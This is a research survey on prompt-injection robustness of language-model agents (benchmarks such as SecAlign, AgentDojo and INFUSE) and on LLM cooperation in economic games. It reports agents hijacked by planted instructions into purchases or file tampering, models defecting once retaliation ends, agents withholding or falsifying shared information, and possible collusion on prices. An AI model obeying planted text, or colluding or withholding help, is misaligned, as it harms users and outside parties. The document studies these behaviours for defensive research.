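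Science and mathematics scores barely changed. The model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues use the chat win rate as their measure of instruction-following, so the drop could be a small trade-off. However, the win rate also depends on style and accuracy, and they don't report results for a copy given the same amount of unrelated training, which might have scored lower too.

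Agents may need more ranks than these four, since the same email tool might deliver messages from both a manager and a new contractor. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes allowing any number of privilege levels, which can differ even within one message. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead uses RL to train a model to reason about how instructions relate before it answers.

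### Stronger models without defences

Some experiments support the trade-off in models without special defences. An appendix to *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) ranks three of Meta's Llama models by how well they follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The model that followed instructions best had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison.

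This is weak evidence, because with only three models the strongest will come out worst on a given benchmark a third of the time by chance. Agreement between benchmarks adds less than it seems to, since they all test the same three models. The researchers call their work a proxy study because they couldn't afford to train models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so they assumed that Meta had done roughly that.

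*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found a similar pattern in teams of agents. In its tests, a compromised agent tried to talk the others into a harmful action, such as an unauthorised purchase. Attacks succeeded for 67.6 per cent of the actions with Llama 8B and 81.7 per cent with Llama 70B. The rates were 62.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5 per cent with GPT-4.1. But the attacker ran on the same model as its victims, so the stronger victims also faced a stronger attacker.

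The same researchers also tested a fixed attack text, which removes this problem. When the text was part of the user's request, the rates were 52.0 per cent for Llama 8B and 64.1 per cent for Llama 70B. When it came from a tool, they were 27.5 and 30.9 per cent. The stronger model was clearly easier to hijack only when the planted text had the same source as the real request, as one would expect if that model took some account of where text came from. The comparison isn't exact because the tool test left out one of the five settings.

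### What defensive training costs

Chen and colleagues also trained the Llama models to resist injection, which tests separability more directly. Their method puts untrusted text in a separate, labelled part of the input. They then take an ordinary request with some accompanying data, plant an unrelated instruction in the data, and produce a good response, which answers the request, and a bad one, which answers the planted instruction. Training minimises

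loss = −log σ(β log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)])

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a response, π₀ the probability it gave before training, β a constant, and σ the S-shaped function from the formula for ability. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data. Models trained this way learned to go by an instruction's position rather than its source, so they ignored whatever instruction came last, which in agent tasks was often the user's own request. In one test, the trained model was robust to injected instructions but completed only 15.5 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When the researchers planted about half of the instructions at the beginning instead, the model completed 84.5 per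 cent.

The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed: SEP (general requests) | 99.7 | 4.0 |
| Attacks that succeed: InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8 | 0.5 |
| Attacks that succeed: AgentDojo (tool use) | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Tasks completed: AgentDojo | 59.8 | 84.5 |
| Tasks completed: WASP (web browsing) | 62.2 | 59.5 |
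| Replies preferred to GPT-4's: AlpacaEval2 | 44.2 | 44.7 |
| Science questions: GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 48.0 |

The result in the first row looks dramatic partly because SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six attempts works. Defensive training lowered the attack success rate for all three Llama models.

The training did little harm to usefulness. The largest drop on any of the eight usefulness tests was 2.7 percentage points, on WASP, which is one of its 37 tasks. The jump on AgentDojo occurred only in Llama 3.3 70B, which often failed to make a usable tool call before the training. Three other models lost about one or two points on that test.

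In one respect, the training made the model better at following instructions. When asked to rephrase a command without carrying it out, the original model did so correctly 19.8 per cent of the time and the trained model 78.9 per cent. A model that obeys every command it reads will fail at this task, and the same weakness makes it less robust to prompt injection.

The training doesn't stop a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that has full access to the model's internals and adapts to it. Training cut the attack's success rate from 87.0 to 20.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98.1 to 47.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger model was still easier to hijack after training, so a version of the trade-off may remain under strong attack, although this compares only two models.

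### Comparisons across developers

If the trade-off were strong, more capable models should generally be easier to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which 464 people attacked 13 models without knowing which one they were attacking. They made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

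The correlation between attack success rate and GPQA Diamond score was −0.31, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly more robust. With only 13 models, however, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so a strong trade-off between capability and robustness is unlikely but a mild one is possible. GPQA Diamond also tests science rather than instruction-following, so the correlation is only indirect evidence about instruction-following.

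The developer seems to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. They didn't vary the recipe themselves, so this is an inference from the differences between companies.

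They also collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models and two more. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That suggests Google made its models both more capable and more robust, but the comparison favours the newer model because the collection included attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro.

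The benchmark *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer command-line tasks, such as repairing software or organising files, with instructions planted in the material they worked with. A language model judged whether the planted instructions had influenced the tested model's actions or decisions, and an automatic check looked for concrete results, such as an altered password file.

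| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeed (judge) | Attacks that succeed (automatic check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 3.2 | 11.4 |

According to the judge, GPT-5 was hijacked about three times as often as the weaker GPT-5-Nano, which fits the trade-off. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit it, because it completed as many tasks as GPT-5 but was hijacked less often. OpenAI apparently improved robustness without losing usefulness, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judge's figures suggest that the hijacking rate halved, while the automatic check suggests that it fell by about a quarter. A comparison with human reviewers also found that the judge tends to miss successful attacks.

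Across models, the attack success rate correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. This is close to the competition's result, but the plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models.

GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it still completed in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs. A model could make this mistake without breaking the ranking rule, because the rule allows it to obey a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the user's request.

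Good instruction-following can help defend a model against prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues told five models not to follow instructions found in the material, and tested them on tasks where attacks had worked especially well. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. The warning is an instruction, so it can only help if the model follows it. The warning's effect on ordinary work varied between models. Task completion rose by 42.4 points for one Gemini model and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google.

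### How a weak model can look robust

A low attack success rate can come from a low m or a low s in the formula, but only a low m will still protect the model once the developer makes it more skilled.

WASP records separately whether the agent was diverted at any point and whether it completed the attacker's task. Before defensive training, Llama 3.3 70B was diverted in 17 of 84 tests (20.2 per cent) but completed the attacker's task in only 2 (2.4 per cent). The model usually failed to finish the attacker's task after being diverted, so the completion rate alone would make it look nearly immune.

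The INFUSE results for Llama 3.2 3B show a similar gap. According to the judge, attacks influenced this small model slightly more often than GPT-5, but produced concrete results less often (16.2 against 25.8 per cent). The judge and the automatic check don't always flag the same runs, so the gap isn't an exact measure of failed attempts. Still, Llama completes only 17.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so it probably fails at many of the attacker's tasks too.

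A test's limits can lower a model's rate, just as a lack of skill can. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the judge's column, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

A model's lack of skill protects it less when the attacker's task is easy. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 planted instructions collected from real web pages. The models only had to summarise each page, and most of the instructions required little more than writing different text. Small models followed the instructions in 4.2 per cent of runs, large open models in 1.2 per cent, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6 per cent. So small models were the most susceptible, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

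Even here, some of the apparent robustness came from runs that ended in errors. Each page appeared in four formats, and in the longest one about a quarter of the runs failed because the page was too long for the model. Plain text gives the fairest comparison because errors were rare (0.7 per cent). In that format, small models followed the planted instruction in 8.0 per cent of runs and the other groups in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent.

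The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1 per cent of runs and the small models in 4.8 per cent, so the ability to recognise an attack may explain part of the difference. But in six cases a model recognised the attack and complied anyway, which reflects a tendency to comply rather than an inability to recognise attacks.

A benchmark can correct for lack of skill by measuring it separately. INFUSE runs most models on the same tasks without an attack, which allows a crude correction: divide the attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks that the model completes. INFUSE also has an automatic score for ordinary tasks, by which GPT-5 completes 62.5 per cent and GPT-5-Nano 21.2 per cent. Dividing the automatic attack rates by these figures gives

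GPT-5: 25.8 / 62.5 ≈ 41 per cent

GPT-5-Nano: 5.6 / 21.2 ≈ 26 per cent

After the correction, GPT-5 is 1.6 times as easy to hijack as GPT-5-Nano, rather than 4.6 times. The correction is too large if the attacker's tasks are easier than the user's, and some of them probably are.

A better control would be to have the user openly request the same action that the attacker wants. Suppose one model completes the action in 30 per cent of runs when the user requests it and in 6 per cent when an attacker plants the request, while another completes it in 90 and 9 per cent. The first model has the lower attack success rate, but it completes the attacker's request a fifth as often as the user's, compared with a tenth as often for the second. The action would have to be harmless, because otherwise a model might refuse the user as well.

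## Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games

An AI agent may have to deal with other agents that work for people with different interests. To measure how cooperative a model is in such situations, researchers mostly use games from economics, in which its choices earn points for itself and the other players. Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason cooperate less than ordinary ones. Two larger studies from 2026 make it doubtful that improving reasoning generally reduces cooperation, because they found that cooperation depends heavily on the developer, the opponents and the rules of the game.

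### The two games and the effect of repetition

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who each want as many points as possible will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

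A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players starts with e points and puts some amount c_i into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, and the players share it equally, so player i ends up with

e − c_i + α(c_1 + … + c_N)/N

The factor α is greater than 1 but less than N. Each contributed point therefore creates more than one point for the group but returns less than one to the contributor. For example, suppose four players have 100 points each and the pool doubles. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 200. A player who keeps all 100 points while the others contribute everything ends up with 250. If only one player contributes, that player ends up with 50.

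Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, because the other player can retaliate later. Suppose that another round follows each round with probability δ, and that the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points once and then 1 point per round. Cooperating is at least as good if

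3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. So if the game is more likely than not to continue, cooperation pays against such an opponent.

This argument breaks down if both players know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a selfish player defects then. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, assumes that the other player reasons the same way, but many opponents don't. The tit-for-tat strategy, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until a single defection in the last round earns 32.

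### Reasoning models in the 2025 studies

A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a study of people, in which those who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more often than those who decided slowly. Li and Shirado asked whether language models show the same pattern.

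They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the four-player game described above, played once, with 100 trials per condition. The model contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, and in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Most of the drop occurred with just five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 57.7 per cent.

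They then compared four pairs of models, again in games played once. The numbers are cooperative choices out of 100.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

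Cooperation fell in every pair, but only the last row compares a model with itself, and there the drop was small. In the other rows, the reasoning model is a separate release with different training. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share their foundations because they came out close together. Even if that's right, the training that made o1 a reasoning model could have changed its cooperation in ways unrelated to reasoning through a particular choice. A model can also be uncooperative without any special reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 was.

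The experiment with GPT-4o does hold the model fixed, so its large drop is the best evidence in the study that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. However, the reasoning may have introduced a goal. The prompt didn't give the model one, yet in one trial the researchers describe, the last of the five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6. Each round, the agents also chose between two groups, one of which let them spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. As in the other study, the prompts stated no goal.

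The ordinary models contributed on average from 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) to 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B). People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for OpenAI's o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding, which the ordinary models never did and o1-mini did 69 per cent of the time.

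o1-mini and Llama differ in developer, size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The only comparison that varies reasoning within one model is between the three settings of o3-mini, where average contributions rose with reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at the medium and 12.6 at the high. The high setting had only one run, so the rise may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the paper's title.

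The o3-mini agents also earned less as they contributed more. Without rewards and punishments, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution, or 47.5 tokens at the high setting. They actually averaged 37.0, less than the 40 tokens they would get if nobody contributed. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, but each punishment costs the group four tokens, so punishments presumably account for the difference. A high contribution rate is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a group cooperates.

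Newer comparisons of models with and without reasoning give little support to the idea that reasoning has a general effect on cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 against 31.0 per cent, the opposite of the earlier result. Overall, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o but made little difference in several other models. None of these studies isolates the effect of training a model to reason, which would take a controlled training experiment.

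### Cooperation among 25 models

Affonso ran 51,906 trials, covering far more models and games than the 2025 studies. Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models played only the scripted opponents. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds at the start.

The models differed little in coordination games, where players do well only if their choices fit together. In one such game, two players get 10 and 7 points if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, which includes skills such as working out what others will guess.

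Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 across the 25 rates. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas played once. If models with similar strategic skills can differ this much in cooperation, those skills don't determine how often a model cooperates.

The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for the three developers with the most models, oldest first.

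| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1, GPT-5 Mini 6.3, GPT-5 Nano 1.5 | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8 | Sonnet 4.5 69.0, Opus 4.5 70.4, Opus 4.6 71.5, Sonnet 4.6 70.9 |

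The fall in cooperation across OpenAI's generations and the rise across Google's both come from the smaller models. Cooperation fell in OpenAI's larger models and then mostly recovered, and GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, the model at the start of the reported decline. At Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their 95 per cent intervals (26 to 46 and 47 to 65) don't overlap. Neither trend is much of a basis for predicting how often the developer's next large model will cooperate.

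The defection rate rises from 49.7 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. It slightly less than doubles, which is still a big change for a company that relies on the older model's behaviour. Affonso wrongly warns that a company switching between these two models would get one that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

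Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 points more than Haiku 4.5, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But Haiku played against other models and the larger ones didn't, and most models respond strongly to what their opponent does. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected. For Haiku, the figures were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent.

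We can use these figures to estimate how much the opponents mattered. If q is the share of rounds in which the opponent has just cooperated, a model's cooperation rate after the first round is

q × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − q) × (rate after defection)

Opus 4.6 had a q of 0.72, giving a rate of 68 per cent, while Haiku had a q of 0.50 and a rate of 37 per cent. If Opus had faced the same mix as Haiku, its rate would have been about 49 per cent, reducing the gap from 31 points to 12. This adjustment is probably too large, because a cooperative model gets more cooperation out of an opponent like tit-for-tat, so part of Opus's higher q came from its own behaviour. Still, a good part of the difference between Anthropic's small and large models may come from their opponents.

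The cooperation rates are rough, despite the number of trials. The nine larger models account for less than 8 per cent of the trials, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Each rate also averages ten different games. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who take turns defecting would score only 50 per cent on cooperation but average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get from always cooperating.

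### Behaviour in the last round

The final round is informative because a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in it. People in comparable experiments still cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Five models cooperated at the following rates, in per cent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
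| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 mostly cooperated while the opponent could still retaliate, and stopped when it no longer could. This strategy scores 32 points against tit-for-tat. Two models with the same overall cooperation rate can thus differ in whether they still cooperate once defection has no consequences. This difference would matter to a company whose agent is about to complete its last transaction with a supplier.

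Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the tenth and last round as in the ninth. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training has led its larger models to pursue cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning often refers to fairness and mutual benefit. However, Affonso acknowledges that the result would be the same if the models didn't apply backward induction. One test would be to ask the model which move earns the most points in the last round. If it answered correctly and still cooperated when it played, a lack of skill wouldn't explain the cooperation.

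### One-shot games, contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found very different results for some of the same models. It tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the models played a game only once, the five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected consistently, in most cases every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

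Reasoning made no visible difference. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without it, and so did Qwen3-30B, a smaller model without special reasoning training. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models.

They then changed the rules in ways that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. One change was a contract in which players agree on payments that depend on their choices. Suppose a lone defector in the standard prisoner's dilemma has to pay the other player 3 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Cooperating against a cooperator earns 3 points, while defecting earns 5 − 3 = 2. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3 points, while defecting earns 1.

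Another was a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the choice to it. A suitable mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. So a player who delegates can't be exploited, and if both delegate, each gets 3 points. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

The researchers also tried repetition, in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and reputation, in which partners changed every round but could see each other's record. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games, on a scale from 0 (what they would earn if everyone defected) to 100 (what they would earn if everyone cooperated).

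| Rules | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, no change | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23 | – |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points become more common, as if users kept switching to the more successful ones. Under the original rules, this selection removed the little cooperation there was, because defectors did better. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it increased cooperation. In theory, all three additions can sustain full cooperation, so the large differences in the middle column reflect how well this mix of models handled them. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

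### Differences between one-shot and repeated play

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every one of Affonso's ten-round games, but almost never in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. It had not seen the opponent move in either case, so either the prospect of further rounds or something else about the prompts made the difference. One obvious candidate is the goal, since Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Affonso's prompts contained only the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice.

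Repetition can account for much of the difference, at least with two players. *CoopEval* gave the models the same goal in every game, and repetition alone raised their share of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 77 per cent. In the three-player public goods game, it raised the share only from 3 to 33 per cent, perhaps partly because a player there can't punish one free-rider without also withholding its contribution from the third player.

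The theory of repeated games doesn't fully explain Affonso's results. The last round was known in advance, so a player that expected its opponent to use backward induction should have defected in every round. Cooperating made sense only for a player that expected its opponent to reciprocate, as several of the scripted opponents did, or that cared about something other than points.

The stated goal probably matters too. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, which stated no goal, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 96 of 100 public goods games. It cooperated far less when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. The goal may not explain all of the difference, because the payoffs also differed and Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step, which had reduced its cooperation before. To separate the effects of repetition and the stated goal, researchers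 would have to run the same models in one-shot and repeated games, each with and without the selfish goal. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale.

Repetition can't explain the differences between developers, since GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 both played ten-round games. The differences also don't show that OpenAI's recent models are uncooperative in general. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 of the 2 points available from mutual cooperation, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that always defected against opponents who retaliate would have averaged 1.4.

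### When defection is a fault

A model told to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can follow that instruction only by defecting. Better instruction-following would therefore reduce cooperation with this prompt, but increase it with a prompt to maximise the group's total. Whether the two properties appear to improve together would depend on which prompt was used.

For the same reason, the cooperation that contracts and mediators produced isn't evidence of a cooperative tendency. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating by their own gain, as they were prompted to do. These results show that the models are good at recognising when cooperation benefits them. This is useful in practice because designers of a marketplace for agents can get cooperation from models whose developers did nothing to encourage it.

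Defection can also be a mistake for a selfish player. GPT-5 Nano defected in nearly every round of Affonso's games, and cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns less than half as much as a mostly cooperative strategy. If the model was trying to earn points, it played badly, and better strategic skill would make it cooperate more.

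When the prompt states no goal, the model's choice is better evidence of its default tendency, but it's less clear which default a developer should want. In one of Li and Shirado's groups, two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents played a repeated public goods game. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions then declined. The user of a GPT-4o agent in that group might reasonably have preferred o1. But all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups, so users would all be better off if everyone chose GPT-4o than if everyone chose o1.

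Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. In one of the four dilemmas in *CoopEval*, two sellers each set a price and cooperate by both charging the maximum, so a customer would prefer the sellers' agents to defect. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff in all these games, so a refusal to cooperate may reflect selfishness, obedience to a selfish instruction or a sensible precaution against exploitation. An experiment in which helping doesn't lower the helper's payoff rules out some of these explanations.

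## Cooperation when helping is free

In the previous section's games, a player who cooperated gave something up, so a selfish or cautious player had a reason to refuse. Yadav and colleagues removed that reason in an experiment where ten copies of a model work in a simulated company and lose nothing by sharing information with each other. The researchers also explicitly told the agents to cooperate, so the experiment tests instruction-following and cooperation together.

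### The simulated company

The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with different ones. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces chosen at random. An agent that holds ten pieces has about a one in 19,000 chance of already having the four it needs for a given task, so at first the agents can complete almost no tasks alone.

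A run lasts 20 rounds. In each round, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. If R_i is what agent i earns, then

R_i = $10,000 × (tasks that agent i submits)

W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10

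The prompt tells every agent to maximise W, the revenue of the whole group. Suppose agent 3 sends agent 1 the last piece that agent 1 needs. R_1 and W both rise by $10,000, while R_3 stays the same. Agent 3's own payoff therefore gives it no reason either to send the piece or to keep it, but the instruction gives it a clear reason to send. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap. A selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting, whereas here refusing to help earns nothing directly. (An agent might still gain over 20 rounds by holding pieces back and trading them, if the others won't share freely.)

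The best policy seems simple: request every missing piece from everyone who has it, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it's complete. An agent that requests its pieces in one round can submit in the next, so two tasks take two rounds. That gives

10 agents × 2 tasks × 20/2 rounds = 200 tasks

A program that followed this policy completed 204 on average. The average exceeds 200 because the agents gradually accumulate pieces. The researchers use 204 as the ceiling and report each model's result as a percentage of it.

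The ceiling is lower than what a group could actually achieve, because it assumes that agents send only what others request. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round, or about 380 in total. The rules seem to allow this, and some models sent a few unrequested pieces. The percentages are fine for comparing models, but they overstate how close the best groups came to perfect performance.

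### Results and the correlation with capability

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, running each five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 161 (78.9 per cent of the ceiling), and GPT-4.1 mini completed the fewest, 12 (5.8 per cent). OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9 per cent, although the smaller and less capable o3-mini reached 50.4 per cent.

The score for o3 stayed low when the number of rounds or agents changed. It reached 15 per cent of the ceiling in runs of ten rounds, 25 per cent in runs of 30, and 18 per cent with 20 agents instead of ten. DeepSeek-R1's results varied more, at 76 per cent for ten rounds, 46 for 20 and 68 for 30, so small differences between models in the main experiment may not mean much.

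The researchers also compared the number of completed tasks with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a test of user preference. The correlation was +0.16, with a p-value of 0.71, which means that if there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 71 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few to establish that. An approximate 95 per cent interval for a correlation r among n models is

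tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The correlation between capability and tasks completed is 0.16 across eight models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to +0.78. The data are therefore compatible with more capable models completing either far more tasks than weaker ones or far fewer. With so few models, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were +0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

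Even with a larger panel, a strong positive correlation could arise from skill alone, because the number of completed tasks depends on skill as well as on willingness to help. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Ren and colleagues' results showed.

The comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can do worse on this task than a weaker one from the same company. It can't show why, because the two models differ in size and training.

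### Separating willingness from skill

A group may complete few tasks because its agents don't share, or because they fail to request the right pieces or submit their work. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to tell these failures apart.

In one condition, the software requests every missing piece of information from every agent that has it, and the agents decide whether to reply. Since no request is left out, the researchers attribute any remaining shortfall to agents that withhold, delay or falsify information, and they treat the result as a measure of cooperation.

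In the other condition, the agents make their own requests and the software answers each one truthfully. No agent can withhold anything, so a shortfall must come from poor requests or from failing to submit finished tasks. The researchers treat this result as a measure of competence. If the software handles both the requests and the answers, the group reaches the ceiling.

The table gives the results as percentages of the ceiling.

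| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (cooperation) | Replies automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |

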